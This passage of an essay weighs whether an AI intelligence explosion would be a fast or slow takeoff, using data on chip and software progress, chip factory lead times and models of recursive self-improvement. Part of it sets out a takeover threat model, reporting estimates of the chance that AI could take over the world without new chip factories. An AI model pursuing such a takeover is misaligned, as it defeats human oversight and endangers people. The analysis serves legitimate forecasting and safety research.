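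The history of textbook algorithms fits the theory badly. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families then known. That share fell in later decades, starting long before serial hardware slowed. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) dates the peak for parallel algorithms to the 1980s, about 20 years before multicore processors became standard. *Progress in Parallel Algorithms* (Tontici, 2024) found that more problems have had parallel than serial improvements since the 1980s. Hanson expected this shift, but it happened much too early for the stall in clock speeds to have caused it.

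People can find many textbook algorithms with pencil and paper, so we wouldn't expect finding them to depend much on hardware. Another reason for the slowdown is that about half of the problems studied already have algorithms whose running time grows as slowly as mathematically possible, according to research cited by Li and colleagues.

Linear programming roughly fits the serial prediction, but mixed-integer programming and satisfiability don't fit a theory in which software slows about as much as hardware. Hanson's prediction about a general slowdown remains untested because parallel hardware is still improving quickly.

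### From similar rates to a soft takeoff

The full argument needs several premises besides the similar rates:

1. Over the decades, software has improved about as fast as hardware.
2. It has done so because better software depends on better hardware.
3. Software will depend on hardware in the same way when AI does the research.
4. It takes years to produce much more hardware and put it into use.
5. Going from human-level AI to superintelligence requires a large increase in effective compute.
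6. Therefore, the takeoff will last years.

The claim that hardware and software improve at similar rates holds up reasonably well in practical fields, but it doesn't by itself rule out a hard takeoff. Suppose hardware and software each double in efficiency every two years, for unrelated reasons. Now suppose AI takes over software research and does it 30 times faster than people, while hardware stops improving. If each doubling is no harder than the last, software efficiency doubles every 24 days and increases a thousandfold in eight months, which is a hard takeoff.

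If software can improve only as fast as hardware does, then software progress would stop without new chips, however clever the AI. The argument against a hard takeoff needs software to depend on hardware this strongly. If better hardware merely helps software research, software might still make most of its progress without new chips. Chess, satisfiability and mixed-integer programming all suggest that software progress depends less on hardware than the argument requires.

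AI research might depend more on hardware than these fields do, since developers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who recalled that around 2011 the field mainly needed better ideas, and that he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times larger. He thought this had reversed by the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because simply training a larger model gave better results on many tasks. If Karpathy is right, the importance of hardware can change a lot within a decade, so it is risky to extrapolate from a long-run average.

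The most direct evidence on AI comes from Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The paper catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama and DeepSeek, two leading families of open models, and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. Nine needed a negligible number of operations, although some of these still had to run on many chips at once. About half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips.

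One of the innovations was the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 running at full speed could perform in about 11 hours.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether a method still helps in larger models, so the innovations took more computation than the figures show, perhaps much more. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of computation fell. If this continued, a typical innovation would need around 1,000 H100s by 2028. That would still be a small fraction of what a leading developer owns, so a company could run many such experiments without waiting for new chips. This is evidence against the view that software progress strictly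 depends on hardware progress, but it doesn't establish how much faster AI researchers could make progress on the same chips.

The premise that the dependence will stay the same once AI does the research is weaker still. Human researchers are expensive and computing power has been getting steadily cheaper, so it made sense to use a lot of computing power to save people's time. Cheap AI researchers would change that tradeoff. Barnett expects that with less compute available, researchers would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. There must be some limit to this, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the need for compute-heavy experiments among the strongest objections to such an explosion. But that limit depends on how well research labour can replace compute, which we can't infer from the similar historical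 rates of hardware and software progress.

The premise about hardware is the easiest to accept, at least for new chip factories. Nobody knows how large an increase in effective compute superintelligence would require. If a tenfold increase were enough, a developer might achieve it with modest software gains and chips it had already ordered. The takeoff could then be hard even if software progress depended heavily on hardware.

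### What would settle the question?

The competing explanations have different implications for software progress if hardware stalls while research funding keeps growing. If Hanson is right, software progress should slow about as much as hardware progress. If growing demand for computing drives both, software should keep improving at about the same pace. In Erdil's model, software progress might even speed up for a while, because people would move money from chips to research.

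AI companies have been hiring researchers and buying chips at the same time, so we can't tell from their overall progress how much each contributed. A cleaner test would give similar research teams of the same size different amounts of compute, then compare how much their best methods improve a model of a fixed size. Researchers could also test whether hardware matters mainly because some algorithms work only at large scale by running new training methods on ten-year-old computers, as Fichte and colleagues did with satisfiability solvers.

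Countries with limited access to chips may provide a rougher test. Barnett predicted that US export controls would probably not slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because they already had enough hardware for the kind of research he studied. If their researchers fall steadily behind in software despite having comparable talent and funding, Hanson's explanation will seem much more plausible.

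The opposite experiment, growing research labour quickly while hardware stays the same, may be more informative about a takeoff. The factoring records of September 2026 were a small example, though much of the gain may have come from a backlog that programmers can clear only once. For AI research, the important measurement is whether software keeps improving faster on a fixed set of chips after AI has worked through the easy gains.

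## Is AI software improving at the same rate as hardware today?

AI software is probably improving much faster than AI chips, but at roughly the same rate as the total compute that developers use to train their leading models. Compute has grown faster than chips have improved because developers also spend far more on it every year. Hanson's claim was about the falling price of computation, so chips are the relevant comparison.

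### Chips, spending and compute

Epoch AI, a research group, measures hardware progress by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, a dollar bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent), which is a doubling every 1.7 years. This is close to the historical pace. The millionfold fall in prices that Hanson described is equivalent to a gain of about 41 percent a year in performance per dollar.

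The gains come in bursts. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figures are also based on each chip's theoretical peak speed, which real programs don't reach.

Training compute has grown much faster than hardware performance per dollar. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that developers of leading language models have increased training compute about fivefold a year since 2020, while their training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by the yearly gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2, so higher spending and better performance per dollar account for essentially all of the growth. Higher spending produced about three quarters of the doublings in compute.

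Some of that money pays for running the chips longer. Training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months by around 2027, when extending them further would no longer be worthwhile. Developers would then need to add chips faster to keep up the trend.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
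| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Cost of training leading models | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | 5 months |

The leading developers' compute has grown faster than chip production because they have taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as total production.

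### How researchers measure software progress

Researchers measure software progress by how much less compute it takes to get the same result than it did a year earlier. In an early example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, with 44 times less compute.

For language models, researchers mostly have to work from published figures. They collect each model's release date, training compute and test scores, and fit a curve relating the three. They can then calculate how much compute a model released a year later would need for the same score.

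Models soon get nearly every question right on any given test, so no single test can measure progress over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They used the equation C = k ln F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its software.

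To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in software. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes with the same training recipe, and got an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If C stays the same, that rise lets ln F fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, halving about every 4.6 months.

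This estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only 12 models. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold progress a year, and the third gives twentyfold. A lower k means extra compute helps less, so software must account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues' range, which also accounts for statistical error, runs from no progress to fiftyfold progress a year.

### The estimates so far

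Epoch AI's best-known estimate comes from an older paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the figure as 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on that study, has since become more doubtful of it. In the group's newsletter in 2026, Ho reported that newer data had widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The study also assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. In fact, the developers with the most compute often have the best software too, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate statistically. The economist Parker Whitfill calculated that, after correcting for this, progress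 might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

But Ho's own best guess is higher, at tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The guess includes improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, which the 2024 study left out.

Other recent work has not narrowed the range much. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and found that software improvements common to the field reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives twofold to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Cunningham and colleagues say the estimates disagree partly because outsiders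 have had little reliable information about training compute since 2024.

Tadepalli pooled four estimates of AI software progress and got an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Tadepalli gave most weight to the compute needed to run a model, because that determines how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips.

The next table compares the central estimates with both measures of hardware. As with the older software, a ratio of 1 means software and hardware doubled equally often.

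| Estimate of software progress | Growth per year | Doublings relative to chip performance per dollar | Doublings relative to training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 5.8 | 1.4 |

All four estimates are within a factor of two of the growth in training compute and more than twice the improvement in chips. If they are right, AI software no longer follows the pattern that Hanson described. But the ranges for the first three estimates reach down to about 1.5-fold a year or lower, which is no faster than chips have improved, so the data don't rule out equal rates for software and chips.

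Even if software has improved as fast as compute has grown, it has mattered more for small models than for performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to training compute. In their data, the best-scoring model at the end of the period had used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best-scoring model at the start. That overstates the usual growth, because the earlier model, Llama 2, was much smaller than the largest models of its day. For small models, the least compute that any major developer needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold.

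### Two changes that depend on scale

All these calculations measure how much software improved, but they don't identify which inventions were responsible. The 2024 study implied that language-model software became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments to find the inventions responsible and see whether known ones could add up to that much.

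Researchers took a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most parts made little difference. A newer way of telling the model the order of the words improved efficiency by 44 percent, a newer activation function (the formula that determines each artificial neuron's output) by 17 percent, and newer schedules for adjusting the speed of learning by less than 5 percent. Together, all such improvements increased efficiency less than tenfold.

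Multiplying the separate gains would overstate the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements at once, they expected a 3.43-fold loss but found only a 1.33-fold one. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would work worse than in the original. Even after they added published estimates for inventions they had not tested, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

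Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the amount of compute. They trained different sizes of both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network that processes text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM with 10^15 operations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16.

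A new rule for balancing model size and training text also became more valuable with scale. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that made their models too large for the amount of training text. A paper from the AI company DeepMind then showed that smaller models trained on more text would perform better for the same compute. The new rule is called "Chinchilla", after the model in that paper.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of a leading model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that the switch to transformers produced a 352-fold gain, a better balance of text and model size a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else a 2.6-fold gain. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total when counted in doublings. At the compute frontier of 2025, which they put at 2 × 10^23 operations, that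 share is 91 percent.

At 2.1-fold a year, software doubled 1.9 times as often as chip performance per dollar, which would put AI just within Hanson's factor of two. For small models, software improved more slowly than hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software for models trained with 10^16 operations improved about 20-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law.

The measured rate of software progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains a series of transformers with ever more compute, all with the same modern mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word. Their software appears to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so that comparison shows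 no progress. An estimate that uses old models as its baseline can therefore show rapid software progress when developers are only using more compute.

This is the best evidence from AI for Hanson's theory that better software depends on better hardware. It fits the version in which people already know a good method but need larger computers to benefit from it, as with the number field sieve. If training compute had stayed small, developers would have had the transformer but gained only a fraction of its benefit. An AI that took over software research on a fixed stock of chips could not count on similar gains from already known methods.

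It could still find a new one, and the same result suggests that this could produce a sudden jump. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, if nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, switching to it would have made the largest training runs about 350 times more efficient at once. That is more than five years of progress at a threefold improvement per year.

The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the estimates for 2023 apply to training runs more than 100,000 times larger. A small error in the slope of either curve would change the result a lot. Developers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so large LSTMs may perform better than estimated. And the experiments did not test better training data or anything invented after 2023.

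### What counts as software progress?

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that people use the phrase "algorithmic progress" for several kinds of improvement that behave quite differently. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who has never trained a language model, and he asked readers to correct him.

Most people think of AI software progress as improvements to the learning algorithm itself. Apart from the transformer and the correction in 2022, Byrnes thinks these improvements have added up to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Chips have improved faster. He puts methods for handling much longer texts in a separate group, which he considers important but can't quantify.

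Engineers also adapt programs to particular chips. This can make a program many times faster than its first version, but the gains are limited because no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity. Better training data is another source of improvement. Some changes give models new abilities, such as using tools or reasoning at length before they answer, and Byrnes doubts that efficiency is a sensible measure of these.

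Byrnes used these distinctions to question a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that software efficiency was rising about fourfold a year. Over seven years this would be a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds unbelievable, although Amodei may have meant only the current rate. Byrnes suspects that some gains are counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, and usage falls to 40 percent because data can't move between them fast enough. Its engineers then bring usage back to 60 percent. If the company reports this as a 1.5-fold software gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has overstated its progress.

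Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from adaptation to the chips and 8 from better data.

On these guesses, learning algorithms improved slightly less than hardware did. All the software gains together multiply to a factor of 100, which is about 2.6 times as many doublings as hardware had. So whether software has improved at about the same rate as hardware or much faster depends largely on whether data counts as software. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithms with a larger gain, a 700-fold fall since 2019 in the time it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2.

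### The role of data

Ho also thinks better data explains much of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, software should have become about a million times more efficient in that time, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Their training data differ more, because developers used to train on barely filtered web pages and now select and rewrite text, generate more of it with AI, and pay experts to produce examples.

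The largest savings in compute come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation can copy an existing model's abilities with little compute, but it doesn't by itself let a developer go beyond the best existing model. It can therefore make software progress look faster than it is at the frontier, where progress matters most for a takeoff.

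Other improvements in data might continue without larger training runs. Ho notes that AI capabilities had recently kept improving even though training compute had hardly grown for a year, and considers better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms. If Ho is right, Gundlach and colleagues' result is less of an obstacle to fast software progress on fixed hardware. However, the benefit of better data might also depend on model size, and Ho does not claim to know how much of the total improvement either explanation accounts for.

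### Gains after pretraining

Most of the estimates mainly cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. These later stages have become much more important since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models have since improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

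Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute. Earlier work estimated that individual improvements made after pretraining were each equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. Nobody can turn these estimates into a reliable yearly rate, because companies publish little about how much compute they use after pretraining. Reasoning models also need more compute for each answer, so some of the compute required has moved from training a model to running it.

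Running a model of a given ability also takes much less compute than it used to. The best direct estimate in Tadepalli's pool is that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test falls about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. A company could use such a gain to run more AI researchers on the chips it already owns. But Byrnes thinks most of the gain comes from distillation, in which small models improve because the large models they learn from keep getting better. If he is right, the gain would slow once developers could no longer train better large models. So far, they have improved those models largely by using more compute.

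## How do production lead times and other delays limit the speed of takeoff?

How long it takes a company to get more computing power depends on how much it wants. It can rent a few hundred chips from a cloud provider within hours. But if it wants more chips than the world's factories can make, somebody has to build another factory, and getting the chips can take five years.

Epoch AI estimated the lead time for expansions of different sizes:

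| What has to happen | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

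From the first row to the last, investment grows about 10,000-fold and lead time grows by four to five years. Each tenfold expansion therefore adds roughly a year, though Epoch AI says the true effect could be half as large.

Longer lead times also make investors wait. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and to check whether each step has paid off before funding the next. When Epoch AI made its estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030. Allowing for longer lead times moves the date to about 2035.

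The best-known exception is Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its Grok models. It held more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and xAI finished it in 122 days, three to six times as fast as usual. But xAI did not have to wait for a new chip factory to be built, because Nvidia was already selling H100s in large numbers.

### The chip shortage of 2026

Chip factories are harder to speed up. Asked about Musk's plans to make chips, C. C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, said that a new factory takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years after that, according to the industry website SemiWiki. The total of three to five years is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

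TSMC's own projects fit this too. In November 2025 it broke ground on a factory for its future 1.4-nanometre process, and it plans to start mass production in the second half of 2028, according to the market research firm TrendForce. (The nanometre figures are names for successive manufacturing processes, and a smaller number means a newer process.) TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, and that factory was still increasing its output in July 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona factory in December 2026 but has not published a production date for it (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

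Some of the shorter lead times now look optimistic. Epoch AI allowed two years for upgrading a factory, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for machines, which come largely from the Dutch company ASML. In December 2026 Wei said that TSMC had no extra wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) to offer its customers, and blamed the equipment makers for delivering too few machines. HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026), a Hungarian report on the remark, adds that ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028.

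Six months may also be too short to buy chips that haven't been made yet. By June 2026 the lead time for TSMC's 3-nanometre process had passed one year, according to *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year* (Tsai, 2026). Renting is still an option, but *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the hourly rent for an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, and chips that old normally get cheaper.

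TSMC still expects its 2-nanometre capacity to grow by 70 percent a year through 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026). But this growth comes mostly from earlier decisions. TrendForce reports that Wei expected TSMC's investment in 2026 to add little to output that year and only slightly more in 2027. At 70 percent a year, capacity grows by about 30 percent in six months. If a takeoff began today and lasted six months, even an excellent new factory design would come too late to add anything. AI might help more by getting extra chips out of existing factories, which is also how TSMC hopes to raise output in the short term.

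### Getting chips without making them

A company can take over existing chips much faster than anyone can make new ones. In early 2026 Anthropic ran short of compute because its revenue and usage were growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, and it had planned for tenfold. In May it agreed to take over the entire capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's original data centre. The deal gave it more than 220,000 GPUs within the month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the data centre cost $12.9 billion, and by the table above, an expansion of that size should take two to three years. Anthropic got the capacity in weeks because xAI had already built the data centre, so the deal didn't increase the world's supply of chips.

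Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen, two AI safety researchers, think a leading developer could make AI much more capable without new factories. They ask whether AI could become powerful enough to take over the world before AI labour has raised chip production more than tenfold above its existing trend. If AI outdoes the top human experts before 2040, they think there is about a 75 percent chance that this is feasible and about a 60 percent chance that it happens. These are personal guesses that they say they might well change.

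The figures are high partly because factories can switch from other products to AI chips. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips made up about 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced production. Converting the rest would have increased the supply of new AI chips almost sevenfold. TSMC's total revenue was about $100 billion a year, so AI companies could outbid its other customers without extraordinary sales.

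A commenter objected that hardware production has always expanded more slowly than algorithms have improved, so past trends already include this delay. Greenblatt replied that past trends don't include it, because AI companies have so far grown by taking a rising share of chip production. At the growth rates of the time, AI would have needed more than all of TSMC's output by 2027. This reply is convincing, but it is evidence against a hardware-driven takeoff as well as for one, since AI's share of chip production can't rise above 100 percent.

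Suppose a developer owns a fifth of all AI chips and uses a third of them for research. If it bought or rented all the others and stopped serving customers, it would have 15 times as much compute for research. This gain would be very fast, but it could happen only once. A developer is also unlikely to get close to all the chips, since its rivals need them for their own research.

If AI needed a much larger supply of chips, other people would have time to notice. Greenblatt and Mallen point out that a developer would have to sell its AI's labour to companies such as ASML, which would show the world how powerful the AI had become and give ASML and the Dutch government some influence over what happened next. A takeoff that relied on better software would involve far fewer people.

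### Simulating the next chip

Designing a chip takes computing time, even before manufacturing starts. Jed Harris claimed that engineers, however clever, have to simulate each new generation of chips on computers of the current generation. Commenters on LessWrong debated this claim, and one calculated how it would limit an AI. If a year of progress in chips includes one month of unavoidable computer time, an AI that did all of the human work instantly would still need that month, so chips could improve at most 12 times as fast. The commenter considered this pretty fast, but not a hard takeoff.

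If nobody can shorten a fraction f of the time a task takes, the largest possible speedup is 1/f. Another commenter supposed that a typical engineer might spend 30 percent of the time waiting for simulations, which would limit the speedup to about 3.3-fold. Faster computers don't necessarily shorten the wait, because the chips that engineers need to simulate also become more complicated.

The commenters disagreed about whether simulation already determined the speed of chip progress. Those who doubted it argued that if simulations had to run one step at a time, progress should have slowed when clock speeds stopped rising, but progress continued. If simulations could run in parallel, Intel could have bought more computers and got ahead of its competitors. The other side replied that chip companies spend only as much on simulation as they need to keep to the industry's schedule, since a faster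 computer will be available in a year or two.

The sceptic seems to have won this argument, but it has little bearing on takeoff. If the human work shrinks from eleven months to an hour, a month of simulation goes from a small part of the total time to nearly all of it. Any step that people now ignore because it isn't the slowest could become the bottleneck in the same way.

Manufacturing causes much longer delays. If a new chip takes a year to design and its factory then takes three years to build, cutting the design time to a month shortens the whole process from 48 months to 37, making it only 1.3 times as fast. Many new designs can use existing factories, but it still takes months or years to make enough of the new chips to matter.

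### When the rounds get shorter

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studied how delays like these affect the mathematics of self-improvement. One of his examples is a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years while people do the research, and then AI running on those computers takes over. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years, never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are.

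In a smooth version of the model, computers after t years are 4/(4 − t) times as fast as at the start. They are twice as fast after two years, four times after three, and eight times after three and a half. As t approaches 4, the speed grows without limit, so the curve has a vertical asymptote.

In Solomonoff's model, the eleventh doubling takes about 17 hours and the twenty-first about a minute. Somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers in that minute. Good's self-improving machines and Yudkowsky's chip engineers follow the same pattern of accelerating improvement, and it breaks down for the same reason.

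Infinitely many generations of machines could fit into a finite time even if speed didn't double with each one. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that it would be enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first. The rounds would then take 2 years, 1/2 year, 2/9 of a year and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth generation were only n times as fast, the rounds would take 2 years, 1 year, 2/3 of a year and so on, and their sum would grow slowly but without limit. About 80 generations would fit into the first ten years, and the number would still be finite at any later date.

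Ord proved a general rule. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. Capability goes to infinity by some finite date if, and only if, two things are true:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in capability add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can end before any given date, and capability is still finite on that date because each round adds a finite amount. If the generation times have a finite total, infinitely many rounds fit into it, and capability passes every level as long as the gains don't shrink too quickly.

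If rounds of self-improvement shorten too slowly, capability never becomes infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each round. Suppose that the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with more than 600 digits, but it is still finite at any given time. Now suppose that the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Although the gains are much smaller, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, because the rounds shorten just fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit.

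It would also take about 100 years to become infinite, so growth that reaches infinity in the mathematics is not necessarily a hard takeoff. The process that never becomes infinite gets further in three years than this one does in decades.

Ord's rule corrects the standard economic models' assumption that improvement is continuous, with the AI benefiting from each small gain the moment it occurs. In those models, capability goes to infinity whenever the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. Ord compares this feedback to the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough to treat as a smooth curve, but a step in AI can last for months.

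### A three-month floor

Generation times seem very unlikely to shrink to zero, because some work, such as running an experiment or training a model, always takes time. If every generation takes at least some fixed amount of time, capability can't become infinite in a finite time.

If no round in Solomonoff's model can take less than three months, the rounds take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later round also takes 3 months.

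| Months since AI took over | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | Infinite | 32 |
| 60 | – | 512 |
| 72 | – | 8,192 |

The floor makes no difference for the first 45 months, so data from that period alone could not show which of the two curves the world was on. Growth during those months is faster than exponential, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. After that, the floor makes growth exponential, at 16-fold a year.

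Ord thinks a real takeoff might go through similar phases. Progress would speed up as AI took over the research, continue for a while at a fast but steady rate, and then level off as the AI approached some limit. The limit could be the best possible use of the available chips, a lack of suitable training data, or a weakness in the original system that its successors inherited.

Growth can also keep accelerating after the generation time has stopped falling, if each round brings a larger gain than the last. Suppose every round takes three months, and the gains are 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold. Capability would have grown 2-fold after three months, 8-fold after six, 128-fold after nine, and more than 32,000-fold after a year. This would be a very hard takeoff, even though capability never becomes infinite.

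Even fairly modest monthly gains can add up to a hard takeoff. Ord considers a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, and 30 percent in the third. He uses this example to show that rising growth rates don't imply a vertical asymptote. If the pattern continued for a year, though, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting value.

Faster growth in such a number is evidence of a takeoff only if the number tracks a broad range of abilities. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, even though its success rate may have risen only from, say, 99.9 percent to 100 percent. Similarly, even unlimited effective compute might not make AI good at tasks where nobody can reliably score the answers, because much recent progress has come from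 training on problems with answers that a computer can check.

### How long does a round of AI research take?

How long a round of self-improvement takes depends on what the AI is improving. Ord estimates that it could take seconds for the scaffold (the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions), months for pretraining, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon. An AI that kept rewriting its own scaffold would probably make some progress, but the underlying model would stay the same.

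The length of a full training run is therefore the most natural candidate for the minimum delay. Three months is a reasonable example, but the length isn't fixed. The longest runs may soon take nine months, though a company in a hurry could stop after three. It would lose two thirds of the computation, but a threefold improvement in software would make up for that.

Better software can also shorten training runs. Suppose that each generation of AI makes training four times as efficient, and the developer uses one factor of two to train a better model and the other to finish sooner. If the first run takes 90 days, the next three take 45, 22.5 and 11.25 days, and even an endless series of runs would take only 180 days in total. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a loop of this kind in 2025. Ord notes that they did not expect it to continue indefinitely, because the training time would eventually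 reach some limit.

Part of that limit comes from training, in which a model learns through a long series of small steps, each starting from the result of the one before. More chips can make each step bigger or somewhat quicker, but the steps still have to run in order. After training, the developer has to test the model, find out what went wrong, and decide what to try next.

Developers also don't have to train a new model from scratch for each round of improvement. They can train an existing model further, give it better tools, or reduce the compute it needs so that more copies can run on the same chips. Such rounds can be much shorter than a full training run, and improvements made after pretraining have already brought large gains. Developers will probably make many quick improvements to the current model, with a larger step whenever a new one is ready. The biggest uncertainty about the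 length of a round is probably how much the quick improvements can achieve before developers need a new model.

A company with enough chips could overlap its training runs, starting a new three-month run every month and releasing a new model every month. But each model could help design only the runs that started after it was finished, so one full cycle of self-improvement (the generation time) would still take at least three months. The time between releases is therefore a poor guide to the generation time. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

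### A million researchers can't do everything at once

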